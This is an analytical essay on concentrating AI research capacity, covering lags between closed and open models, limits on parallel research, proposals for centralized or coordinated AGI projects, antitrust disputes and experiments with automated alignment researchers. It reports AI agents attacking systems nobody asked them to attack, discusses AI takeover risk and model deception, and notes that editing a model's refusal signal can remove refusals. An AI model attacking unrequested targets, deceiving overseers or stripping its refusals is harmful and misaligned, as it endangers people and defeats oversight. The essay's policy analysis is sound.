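A capability gap shows how good someone's automated researchers are, but not how many of them that person can run. That number depends on chips, but outsiders can mostly estimate only the compute used for training, which is a poor guide to it. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4, and that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴, or 86 times less, to train Kimi K2.5 half a year later. Kimi still scored slightly higher (148.2 against 147.4). Epoch AI labels the Grok figure speculative, but even a large error would leave a wide gap in training compute between two models of similar ability.

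Running a model also takes chips. In August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at once on Anthropic's main internal platform, according to a Reuters story published by KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. A university group that downloads Kimi has a model about three months behind, but may be able to run only a few copies. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, was growing much faster than supply. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since GPT-4's release. Research capacity is therefore probably more concentrated than the index gaps suggest. This concentration matters most for large research programs. OpenAI's October proofs needed very little computing, and a single dangerous result may not need much either.

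Laboratories also differ in how much of their research AI already does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out figures the company wants the public to have on how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where computing power goes. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March. Claude worked with people on more than 90% of the research and was not fully autonomous in any of it.

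The 26% comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models, on a scale that Epoch AI developed. It describes who did the work, not how much faster it went. Thomas Kwa, of the nonprofit evaluator METR, analyzes why faster coding may add less than it seems to, though some of his colleagues disagree. If half of a researcher's time goes to non-coding tasks that can't be shortened, even instant coding would at most double their output.

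Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that AI would have to make researchers about 5 times faster to double the pace of AI progress, while Anthropic's estimate implies closer to 40 times.

METR tried to measure the pace directly, with unusual access to Anthropic's data and staff from August to October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup in October, mostly by helping human researchers. In a separate report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's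 early warning threshold for automated research.

Readers cannot check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping rivals. METR still had much better evidence than in May, when it criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

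Only part of this capacity goes to protective work. In a sample week in July, safety took about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research, and 12% of the part that AI carried out itself. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because, when work advanced safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability. AI safety is also only one kind of protective research. Still, the steerer in the timing model spends half its capacity on defense, so a laboratory's whole capacity should not be used as *k*.

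### Why a share of capacity does not buy the same share of discoveries

Even if someone established that one steerer held 60% of the world's research capacity, that steerer would not necessarily make 60% of the discoveries. The economist Philip Trammell (2026) explains why in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

A manufacturer that doubles its labor, machines and land can double its output by making more of the same goods, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because a design only has to be worked out once. Extra researchers speed up progress only if someone can divide the work into different useful parts, have them done at the same time and combine the results.

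In the standard economic models of research, doubling the number of researchers might speed up progress by 41% instead of 100%, but every further doubling brings the same proportional gain, without limit. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

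He therefore caps the effective research input at min(*S*, *P*), the smaller of the research input someone has (*S*) and the amount that current tools allow to work usefully at once (*P*). Better "parallelization technology", such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents, raises *P*. Trammell thinks *S* has usually been the tighter limit. Automated researchers could multiply *S* so quickly that *P* becomes the limit instead.

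Suppose a leader has 40,000 agents for a problem and a rival has 10,000, but each can usefully put at most 20,000 to work on it at once. The leader has 80% of the agents but does 67% of the useful work. If each doubling of useful work speeds up progress by 41%, the leader progresses only 1.41 times as fast as the rival, despite having four times as many agents.

The long-run outcome depends on how fast *P* grows. If *P* keeps up with *S*, better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, as the standard models predict. If *P* grows more slowly than *S* but faster than the technology itself, progress still explodes, but later. If *P* grows just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

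AI research can only go so fast, for two reasons. Many computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments at the same time but don't shorten any of them. A million agents also need different plans and have to learn from one another's results, because they can't try everything at once. A model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings.

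Trammell lists reasons why automation might still speed up research enormously. Agents can share code and experiment logs without years of training, which could bring a large one-time jump in *P*. Each agent could also become a better researcher, and developers might learn to make copies of a model think less alike. Today's copies share biases, and he suspects that a hundred Einsteins would have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. Hardly anyone has studied the limit on this speedup. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time to see when extra agents stop helping.

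If he is right, a large holder can work on many problems at once but gets little extra speed on any one of them. A small group that put everything into a single dangerous project could be closer behind than its share of the chips suggests. In the timing model, research time falls in proportion to capacity, so near the ceiling the model would overstate both how much a large share helps the steerer and how quickly offense arrives when everyone's capacity grows.

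### Whether low-budget developers catch up anyway

Trammell's ceiling limits how much research a leader can use. Another argument concerns how much the leader's models improve as it spends more on training. A 2026 research brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy summarizes *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a working paper by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson. The paper compares a leader whose training budget grows 3.6-fold every year with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000. Both train on the same kind of data and benefit from better chips and algorithms. According to the brief, effective computing power doubles about every eight months.

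The measure of quality is loss, or how badly a model predicts text. Under the assumed scaling laws, loss falls toward a floor as computing power grows. A simple version is *L* = *L*₀ + *a* × *C*^(−*α*), where *L*₀ is the floor, *C* is effective computing power, and *a* and *α* are positive constants. If the meek developer has *C*ₘ, its loss is *a* × *C*ₘ^(−*α*) above the floor, so no leader can be further ahead than that, even with unlimited money. As progress in chips and algorithms raises *C*ₘ, this maximum lead shrinks toward zero.

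The process is slow, however. If both start with the same budget, *α* is 0.15 (about what the best-known scaling law implies), and effective computing power per dollar doubles every eight months, the gap in loss widens for about four years. After ten years it is still 62% of its peak. The real leaders are well past the start, and the researchers think the largest advantages of huge budgets may already have arrived. Even so, the argument is more relevant to permanent concentration than to a lead that has to last for the next two years.

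The result also depends on everyone learning from the same data. The researchers are unsure whether it holds when models learn from synthetic data, or from data chosen during training, because such models might learn skills that no human text contains. It may also fail in competitive settings, such as attacking and defending computer systems, where a small difference in ability can decide who wins.

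The evidence so far is mixed. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted by 4o4-ai, finds it "surprising" that closed models did not pull further ahead given their advantage in computing power. But Epoch AI's estimate of the lag rose from three months to four. Its index has also climbed almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before, so each month of lag now represents a larger difference in ability.

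### What could lengthen or shorten a lead

Theft could end a lead overnight. A thief who copied the files containing a model's weights would skip the research and training and would need only chips to run the model. A laboratory that keeps a model internal reduces the number of places it could be stolen from, but insiders and hackers could still reach the files.

Copying through outputs, or distillation, is slower. A developer collects many of a stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them. This requires access to the stronger model, so a lead lasts longer if that model is kept internal than if it is sold. Ideas leak too, which is why Anthropic wanted METR's evidence redacted. Trammell points out that AI researchers, unlike human ones, will presumably not leave to start a rival company. Fewer ideas may leak this way as AI researchers take over more of the work.

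Lambert, in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), suggests that closed developers could also pull ahead in one area by training directly on user feedback. Developers who release weights for others to run see much less of that feedback.

Chip export controls slow a rival's training and limit how many automated researchers it can run. The comparison between Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 suggests that they are less useful for keeping a rival from having a good model at all. The MIT researchers expect chip controls to become less effective, and think governments may eventually need to regulate data, algorithms and new research as well.

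China could lengthen the lead over open models by holding back its own. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

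Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro a week later and published the weights on schedule, so the draft has not stopped such releases. Licensing would still let Beijing delay future ones. Without Kimi, the leading open model in Raschka's comparison might have been Amazon Ergo, and the lag would have been nearly six months instead of three.

### How long a leader could keep a line of research closed

These figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose a laboratory discovers that its newest model can do some dangerous piece of research, and blocks that use in everything it sells. The time until outsiders can do the research with an open model is

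*W* = *h* + *g* + *r* − *d*.

Here *h* is how long the laboratory has the capability before any public model does, *g* is the lag from public closed models to open ones, and *r* is how long outsiders need for the research once they have a good enough model. The laboratory's lead is shortened by *d*, the time the laboratory takes to notice the danger and design a protection.

| | Cautious case (months) | Generous case (months) |
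|---|---|---|
| Internal head start, *h* | 1 | 6 |
| Lag to open models, *g* | 3 | 7 |
| Outsiders' research time, *r* | 0 | 2 |
| Time to notice and design a protection, *d* | 1 | 1 |
| Time left for deployment, *W* | 3 | 14 |

The cautious case uses Raschka's lag, and the generous case uses the top of the range for hacking. The other values are guesses, and *d* is the most doubtful. One month may be realistic for a software repair but is very optimistic for a vaccine.

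| Protection | Deployment lag | Does it fit into 3 months? | Does it fit into 14 months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser repair that installs itself | Days to weeks | Yes | Yes |
| Vaccine against a new pathogen | Covid-19: about 11 months from the published genome to the first major Western approval; after 2 years, about half the world had completed a first course | No | Only the first doses |
| Post-quantum encryption | More than 2 years since the first NIST standards, and still unfinished | No | No |

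Even short lags can be dangerous. Epoch AI found that the open model GLM 5.3 could build working one-click attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

The estimate assumes that every laboratory with a comparable model also holds back. A leader acting alone might have hours instead of months, as the two VP ≠ VNP proofs suggest. Even a leader that always stays three months ahead of open models cannot keep any particular capability from them for much longer than three months, although its better models could keep improving the defenses.

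Three months is still a long time for automated research, judging by OpenAI's mathematical results. A leader could plausibly invent many software defenses, and even design a vaccine, before open models caught up, though deploying them would take longer.

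## Concentrating the capacity in one project or a few

A laboratory that holds back a dangerous result delays it by only hours if a competitor is about to reach the same one. Advocates of centralization would solve this by having one project, or very few acting together, hold the most capable AI, with no close competitor.

### What centralizers hope to gain

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* favors at least a short monopoly on developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would let the holder steer development. The holder could slow down at critical moments, and even pausing for a few months at a time could be very valuable. It could also speed up uses of AI that have less economic or military value, ban particularly dangerous ones, and protect the model's weights more easily. Competing companies and governments have little reason to work on things that bring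 neither money nor military strength, so some protective research may depend on a holder who can ignore the competition.

Competition also makes it hard for any one laboratory to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which every laboratory might prefer that all of them slow down, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do. A single project could slow down without the agreement of any other laboratory in its country.

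Extra time may also be more useful than it used to be. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that slowing AI in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak for significant deception or hacking. He compares slowing then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks another year or two of research on today's models, before they reach critical capabilities, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Amodei isn't proposing a single project, but his argument supports the centralizers' case, since automated researchers could do protective work during a pause.

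One project would give thieves fewer targets. Suppose a thief has a 50% chance of stealing a single project's weights. With three projects, the thief might have to split the effort and have a 33% chance against each. The chance of stealing at least one set of weights would be 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. Each project would have to cut the thief's chance to about 21% for the overall risk to match the single project's 50%. This assumes the attempts are independent and all three models are equally worth stealing.

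In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose restricting capabilities that favor attackers, such as designing pathogens and attacking critical infrastructure. Attackers have an advantage against power grids and water systems, for example, because operators can leave software unrepaired for years when they can't interrupt service.

Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore want governments to track advanced AI chips as they track enriched uranium, and companies to guard their model weights and research ideas. AI services would refuse to help terrorists but give vetted virologists access. Governments would agree to prohibit the release of weights for models as capable as expert virologists. These measures would give governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment, but would not prevent misuse permanently.

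They nevertheless oppose a monopoly. They want to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and small hostile states, but they expect several major powers to have advanced AI, and they call their plan "multipolar". Their argument supports restricting who can use certain capabilities, but not having only one developer.

### Whether one project would deliver these gains

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares one Western project with several on racing, security and concentration of power.

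A single project would reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside it could still compete, and regulation could slow the companies without merging them. Competition also encourages some safety work, because it gives companies reasons to look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

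The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. Pooling all Western chips might lengthen the American lead, which would leave more time to slow down later. But a single project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive. China might also pool its own chips or try to obstruct the project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China might find it politically harder to pause.

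The effect of a merger on the American lead depends on China's response, as an invented example shows. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and merges three equal laboratories. If each doubling of research input speeds up progress by 41%, tripling it makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. If China doesn't respond, the lead grows to about 18 months after a year. If China gets the same speedup, the lead shrinks to about five months, because China needs less time to cover the same ground. Hospitals and network operators would then have less time to install any protection the project invented. Trammell's limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once could make the speedup smaller in either case.

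Hadshar and Davidson are also unsure whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to protect and could draw on the government's best security experts. But it would attract more determined attacks, perhaps earlier, and the government could help several companies protect themselves instead. A very large project might also have more staff and buildings to attack than several small ones. Hadshar and Davidson think one project would stop weaker thieves more reliably than it would stop China, which would have the skill and a stronger motive.

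They are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would face no Western competitor with the expertise and incentive to expose its abuses. It would have less reason to sell its best systems to others, and it would probably work more closely with one government. This could make a coup easier.

They find it "very unclear" whether centralizing would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would be harmful because it would concentrate power. They think the quality of the arrangement matters more than the number of projects. They say they could be wrong if several projects are impossible to secure, if regulation fails to stop companies from racing, or if the danger from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) outweighs the danger from concentrated power. They put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, so someone who thinks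 it much more likely could accept the rest of their analysis and still favor one project.

Events since 2024 have weakened Hadshar and Davidson's assumption that regulating Western companies would be fairly feasible. In September 2026 President Trump rejected calls for AI regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Anthropic set out to make companies compete on safety, and Amodei now thinks they also need to slow down. These are reasons to doubt that well-regulated competition is the realistic alternative to a national project. But a national project would depend on the same government. Hadshar and Davidson expected this problem, noting that good regulation and a good central project both require the US government to do its job well.

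### More projects, more chances of a misaligned system

A commenter on Hadshar and Davidson's analysis objected that it left out a danger of having several projects. Each attempt to build AGI is like drawing a ball from Bostrom's urn, where some balls are misaligned systems, so more projects mean more draws even if nobody races. If one misaligned system can cause a catastrophe that the aligned ones cannot prevent, the world should make as few attempts as possible.

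One of the two authors replied that a single success could also rescue the others. A laboratory that found a reliable way to align AI could share it, or use its own aligned AI to test other companies' systems. The two views give opposite advice. Suppose each project independently has a 40% chance of building an aligned system:

| Number of projects | Chance of a good outcome if one misaligned system is enough for disaster | Chance of a good outcome if one aligned system is enough to prevent it |
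|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 6% | 78% |
| 5 | 1% | 92% |

The number of projects matters much less if they all succeed or fail together, which is plausible when they use similar methods and data.

The disagreement is therefore about the offense-defense balance between AI systems. The commenter thinks attack is easier, because people are easy to kill and an AI could extort cooperation by threatening them and their families. The author thinks one good project helps more than one bad project harms for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI can design world-ending weapons. A single project also risks producing a misaligned system with no rivals, whereas with several projects, aligned systems might help contain it.

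The commenter doubted that companies would give valuable methods to competitors, and argued that stopping the others would amount to centralization anyway. The two authors use "centralization" more narrowly, to mean a single project doing all the pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Requiring several companies to get permission for large training runs would not count, and it can slow them down while leaving several of them able to expose one another.

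The number of projects can also be a misleading guide to the total risk. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses limiting each company's risk of irreversible AI takeover to roughly 1% a month. If three companies each ran an independent risk of that size, the total would reach about 40% after 17 months, against 16% for one company. But if the risk depends on how much new capability people develop, a merged project doing the work of all three would run the same total risk. Merging would then help only if the new project took more care or did less risky work.

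### What each design could steer

| Design | What it could steer | What it would leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| National project | The work of the country's leading developers | Research in other countries, including open-weight models |
| International project | Large training runs in member countries, and its own research | Smaller models, and countries that refuse the terms |
| Pre-training body | When stronger general models appear, and what they learn first | How companies adapt them, and what customers research |
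| Agreement among laboratories | The pace of the most capable models, or one dangerous line of work | Companies outside it, and everything it does not mention |

### A national project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has proposed a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. In Hendrycks and colleagues' description, the government would use emergency powers to send AI chips to a project aimed at a "strategic monopoly". This design could give the most control over which technologies come first, because one management would assign the chips, staff and automated researchers of a whole country's leading developers. But the project's aim would push it toward military work, so the pathogen defenses and software repairs that supporters of centralizing hope for would compete with weapons for the same capacity.

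Hendrycks and colleagues think other states would not let such a project finish. China could watch it by satellite, bribe insiders to tamper with the training data, attack its cooling or power systems, or, as a last resort, fire missiles at it. Burying the data centers would make them take three to five times as long to build. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and expect fear of sabotage to deter states from seeking a monopoly.

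*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also treats deterrence as a promising alternative to racing, but notes that it would probably slow AI progress without halting it permanently. If projects became very hard to hack or otherwise sabotage, states could enforce deterrence only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

A national project would also struggle to keep its weights from China. Hendrycks and colleagues think security good enough to stop a superpower could take years. Such security would also drive away Chinese nationals, who make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most US AI companies. Keeping the weights from terrorists is more realistic. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a public release of weights that could help people make weapons of mass destruction potentially far worse than theft by a rival state. If China stole the weights and kept them secret,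 the project would lose its monopoly, but the dangerous capability would not reach everyone.

The project would be failing if China merged its own laboratories and caught up on capability tests, or if attackers began sabotaging American data centers. A less visible sign of failure would be managers skipping a planned pause because they thought China was too close behind.

### An international project

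An international project would reduce the danger of one country controlling the result. Forethought's proposal is modeled on Intelsat, the consortium that governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States would found the project with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply chain. Other countries, including China, could buy a share.

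The United States would hold 52% of the votes and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States could block a major decision but could not pass one alone.

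The draft treaty's list of major decisions covers choosing a contractor, deploying a model, releasing its weights and limiting what values it may have, but not deciding what the AI should research. The United States could therefore apparently set research priorities by itself. The other founders would have kill switches for the data centers, but shutting down the whole project is a drastic way to object to a research program. Members who wanted a real say over the order of technologies would need to add research priorities to the list.

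Members would ban training runs above 10²⁷ calculations unless the project approved them and inspectors checked that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research. The limit is about twice Epoch AI's estimate of the calculations used to train Grok 4, but more than 170 times its estimate for Kimi K2.5, which is newer and slightly better. As methods improve, developers could match today's best models while staying under the limit. The project could lower the limit over time, but it would then have to inspect many more developers.

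Countries left outside might try to steal the weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack. In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought argues that they are more likely to do so if they fear the project will end up ruling the world. It proposes that the project share profits and access to models with countries that neither exceed the training limit without permission nor attack members, and promise not to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke these conditions would lose all AI-related trade.

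The note on the international project supports the idea only tentatively. Its author worries about untested governance, bureaucracy and concentrated power, and has since become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment. Warning signs would include a member hiding a large training run, the United States ignoring a vote it had lost, or a founder disconnecting the kill switches. If China refused to join and sped up, the project would lose much of the time it was meant to provide.

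### One body that only does pre-training

Hadshar and Davidson also suggest a central project that would do only pre-training and safety testing. It would have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell access. In a more detailed version, the project could train AI agents for its own AI research but could not sell services, lobby politicians or use its models for anything else.

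Such a body could decide when the next jump in general ability happens, while companies and their customers would choose most of the research topics. It could also leave data about making viruses more dangerous out of pre-training, so no company would start with a model trained on it. This arrangement comes closest to withholding a few dangerous capabilities while letting others choose their own research.

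The boundary would be hard to maintain, though. Developers now get part of a model's ability from training after pre-training, so companies with enough data could restore some of what the body left out. If companies received the weights, thieves would again have many places to steal them from. The body would also run its own automated researchers, probably the best in the country, and only its own rules would keep them on permitted work. Hadshar and Davidson warn that a government can drop such rules more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

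A growing gap between the models the body used internally and those it shared would be a sign of failure. So would "temporary" permission to take on other work, and tests showing that companies' adapted models had regained a withheld ability.

### An agreement among a few laboratories

An agreement between companies would let them remain separate. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed one in which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work and tell the others, who would pause related work. They would resume only after they had adequate safeguards. Such an agreement could delay research related to one danger while other research continued.

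Most of the calls in 2026 were for slowing the most capable AI in general. In June, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it (Bloomberg Government, *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters*, 2026). In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for preparation, not an immediate slowdown.

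Amodei went further on September 12. He argued that AI progress had sped up drastically since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also cited a swarm of OpenAI agents that had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so the evaluators could check that companies kept their commitments. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what other companies did. Second, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026),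 state lawmakers had already urged the companies to work together and called coordination probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

AI Futures Project proposes more specific rules for the US government to impose. The simplest is a temporary pause in improving the most capable models. Another would require companies to devote, for example, 70% of their computing power to serving outside customers and 25% to safety research whose results they publish. Publication discourages cheating, because a company that disguised ordinary AI research as safety work would be sharing it with competitors.

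Instead of these shares, a rule could limit companies' AI research to using models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Under the most ambitious rule, outside assessors would estimate each company's risk and the government would cap it. This could allow faster work when it was safe, but companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use the process to punish a company it disliked.

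The 70% rule would slow the companies' own AI research but give little control over what AI discovers in other fields. It would also move research capacity to customers, who could use it for protective or dangerous work. The fixed shares would provide most of their extra time early, although AI Futures Project thinks time is more valuable later, when more capable AI can help with safety research.

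Slowing down could also use up the members' lead. If they progressed at half speed while open-weight developers kept their pace, a three-month lead would disappear in six months. AI Futures Project expects Chinese companies to slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to copy from and less advanced methods to steal. But they might not slow down as much as the members, who would need to check regularly whether their lead was shrinking.

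### The antitrust suit

Under US antitrust law, an agreement between competitors to hold back their products can be illegal, even if their motives are good. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*) reports that the complaint relies largely on public statements from September 12, in which Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis welcomed Amodei's proposals. It also cites the employees' statement from July. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation.

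Publicly agreeing with an essay is much less than making a detailed plan, and the companies had not yet shown that they were slowing down. But the suit could discourage them from negotiating such a plan. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow some safety discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new laws, according to Fortune.

Critics suspect that the companies want protection from competition. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. A slowdown that kept the companies in their current order would benefit Anthropic. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose another structure for safety talks.

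Federal officials were skeptical too. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that sought both regulation and antitrust exemptions. The administration later called the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

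Existing law may already allow some cooperation. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have several legal ways to cooperate on safety, with different degrees of protection and oversight. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors whether an agreed slowdown needs special protection. One of the two answers it offered was that existing antitrust principles are enough.

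An agreement to withhold one dangerous capability would probably be easier to defend under antitrust law than an agreement to slow down generally, since the companies would still compete on everything else. It would also more directly address the worry about the order in which technologies arrive. If governments want a general slowdown, they can avoid much of the antitrust problem by requiring it themselves, as AI Futures Project recommends.

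Outside evaluators could tell that an agreement was failing if a company denied them access, relabeled capability research as safety work, or kept using a new model for AI research after the rules had barred that use. If the members' models kept improving as fast as before on independent tests, the agreement would not be slowing anyone. If the members did slow down and Moonshot's open models caught up with them, the members would no longer be able to hold anything back.

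## Checking that the holder can and will steer

The point of concentrating research capacity is to gain time, which helps only if the holder uses it to steer toward protection. The holder must be able to tell protective from dangerous research in advance and judge which projects are worth doing. Its automated researchers must do the work honestly. The holder also needs a reason to use them for protection when products or further AI progress would pay better.

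Most of the relevant experiments from 2026 are about judgment and honesty. They suggest that a holder can already steer well toward goals that a computer can score. When nobody can score the result, AI systems are not much better than chance at choosing between projects.

### When a computer can score the result

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave automated researchers the protective task of training small open-weight models to misbehave less. They chose ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) and following malicious instructions hidden in documents.

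For each failure, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and sent it to a separate evaluator. The agents could read one another's results but could not copy a stronger model's answers or use the test questions. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

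Chen and colleagues scored a method on each benchmark by the share of the possible improvement it achieved, (new − old)/(perfect − old). They combined three to five benchmarks per failure with a geometric mean, so a method that scored 90% on two benchmarks and zero on a third would score zero overall. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

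Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the agents. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and kept the best, so luck inflates the agents' result. At about $4 an hour each, running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the chips, while one person's eight hours cost $1,200 at $150 an hour.

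Human guidance did not help either. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. That makes sense when every attempt is scored quickly, because a poor first idea does little harm. But people had already steered the work by choosing the ten failures and the benchmarks. When agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize, so a holder that chooses its measures badly will get poor results even from good researchers.

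The approach may also work on commercial models. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and brought its score to 65% on a behavioral audit covering the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

Automated researchers have nothing to optimize when a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test for it. Other failures may appear only after days of independent work, so each trial is slow. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. A holder that let its automated researchers work on whatever they improved fastest would drift toward capability without deciding to.

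A method developed for protection can also be used for harm. The agents' defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful, included editing the internal signal associated with refusing. People can edit the same signal to remove refusals.

### Choosing between projects that nobody can score

Most choices about the order of technologies have no benchmark. Nobody can run a test today to learn whether better air filters or a new type of vaccine will matter more in five years, so someone has to judge the proposals.

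*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measures how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher, strongly confident, scored one at least two points above the other. The model has to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred.

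The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree 77% of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to think, which is some evidence of real ability. None of the other frontier models tested scored clearly above chance.

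Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that answered the original question closely, even though they were instructed not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs of proposals that shared a question.

Researchers also agreed with one another less than the 77% figure suggests. They reached 77% only on the clearest cases, and before any discussion or filtering they agreed with one another's preferences only 53% of the time. They spent an average of six minutes on each of 15 proposals, followed by an hour of discussion. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement objected that neither people nor models had enough resources to form a considered opinion, and more time might improve both scores. Still, if specialists in a field this small can hardly agree on which of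 two proposals is better, a holder can't fix its models' poor judgment just by asking a few experts.

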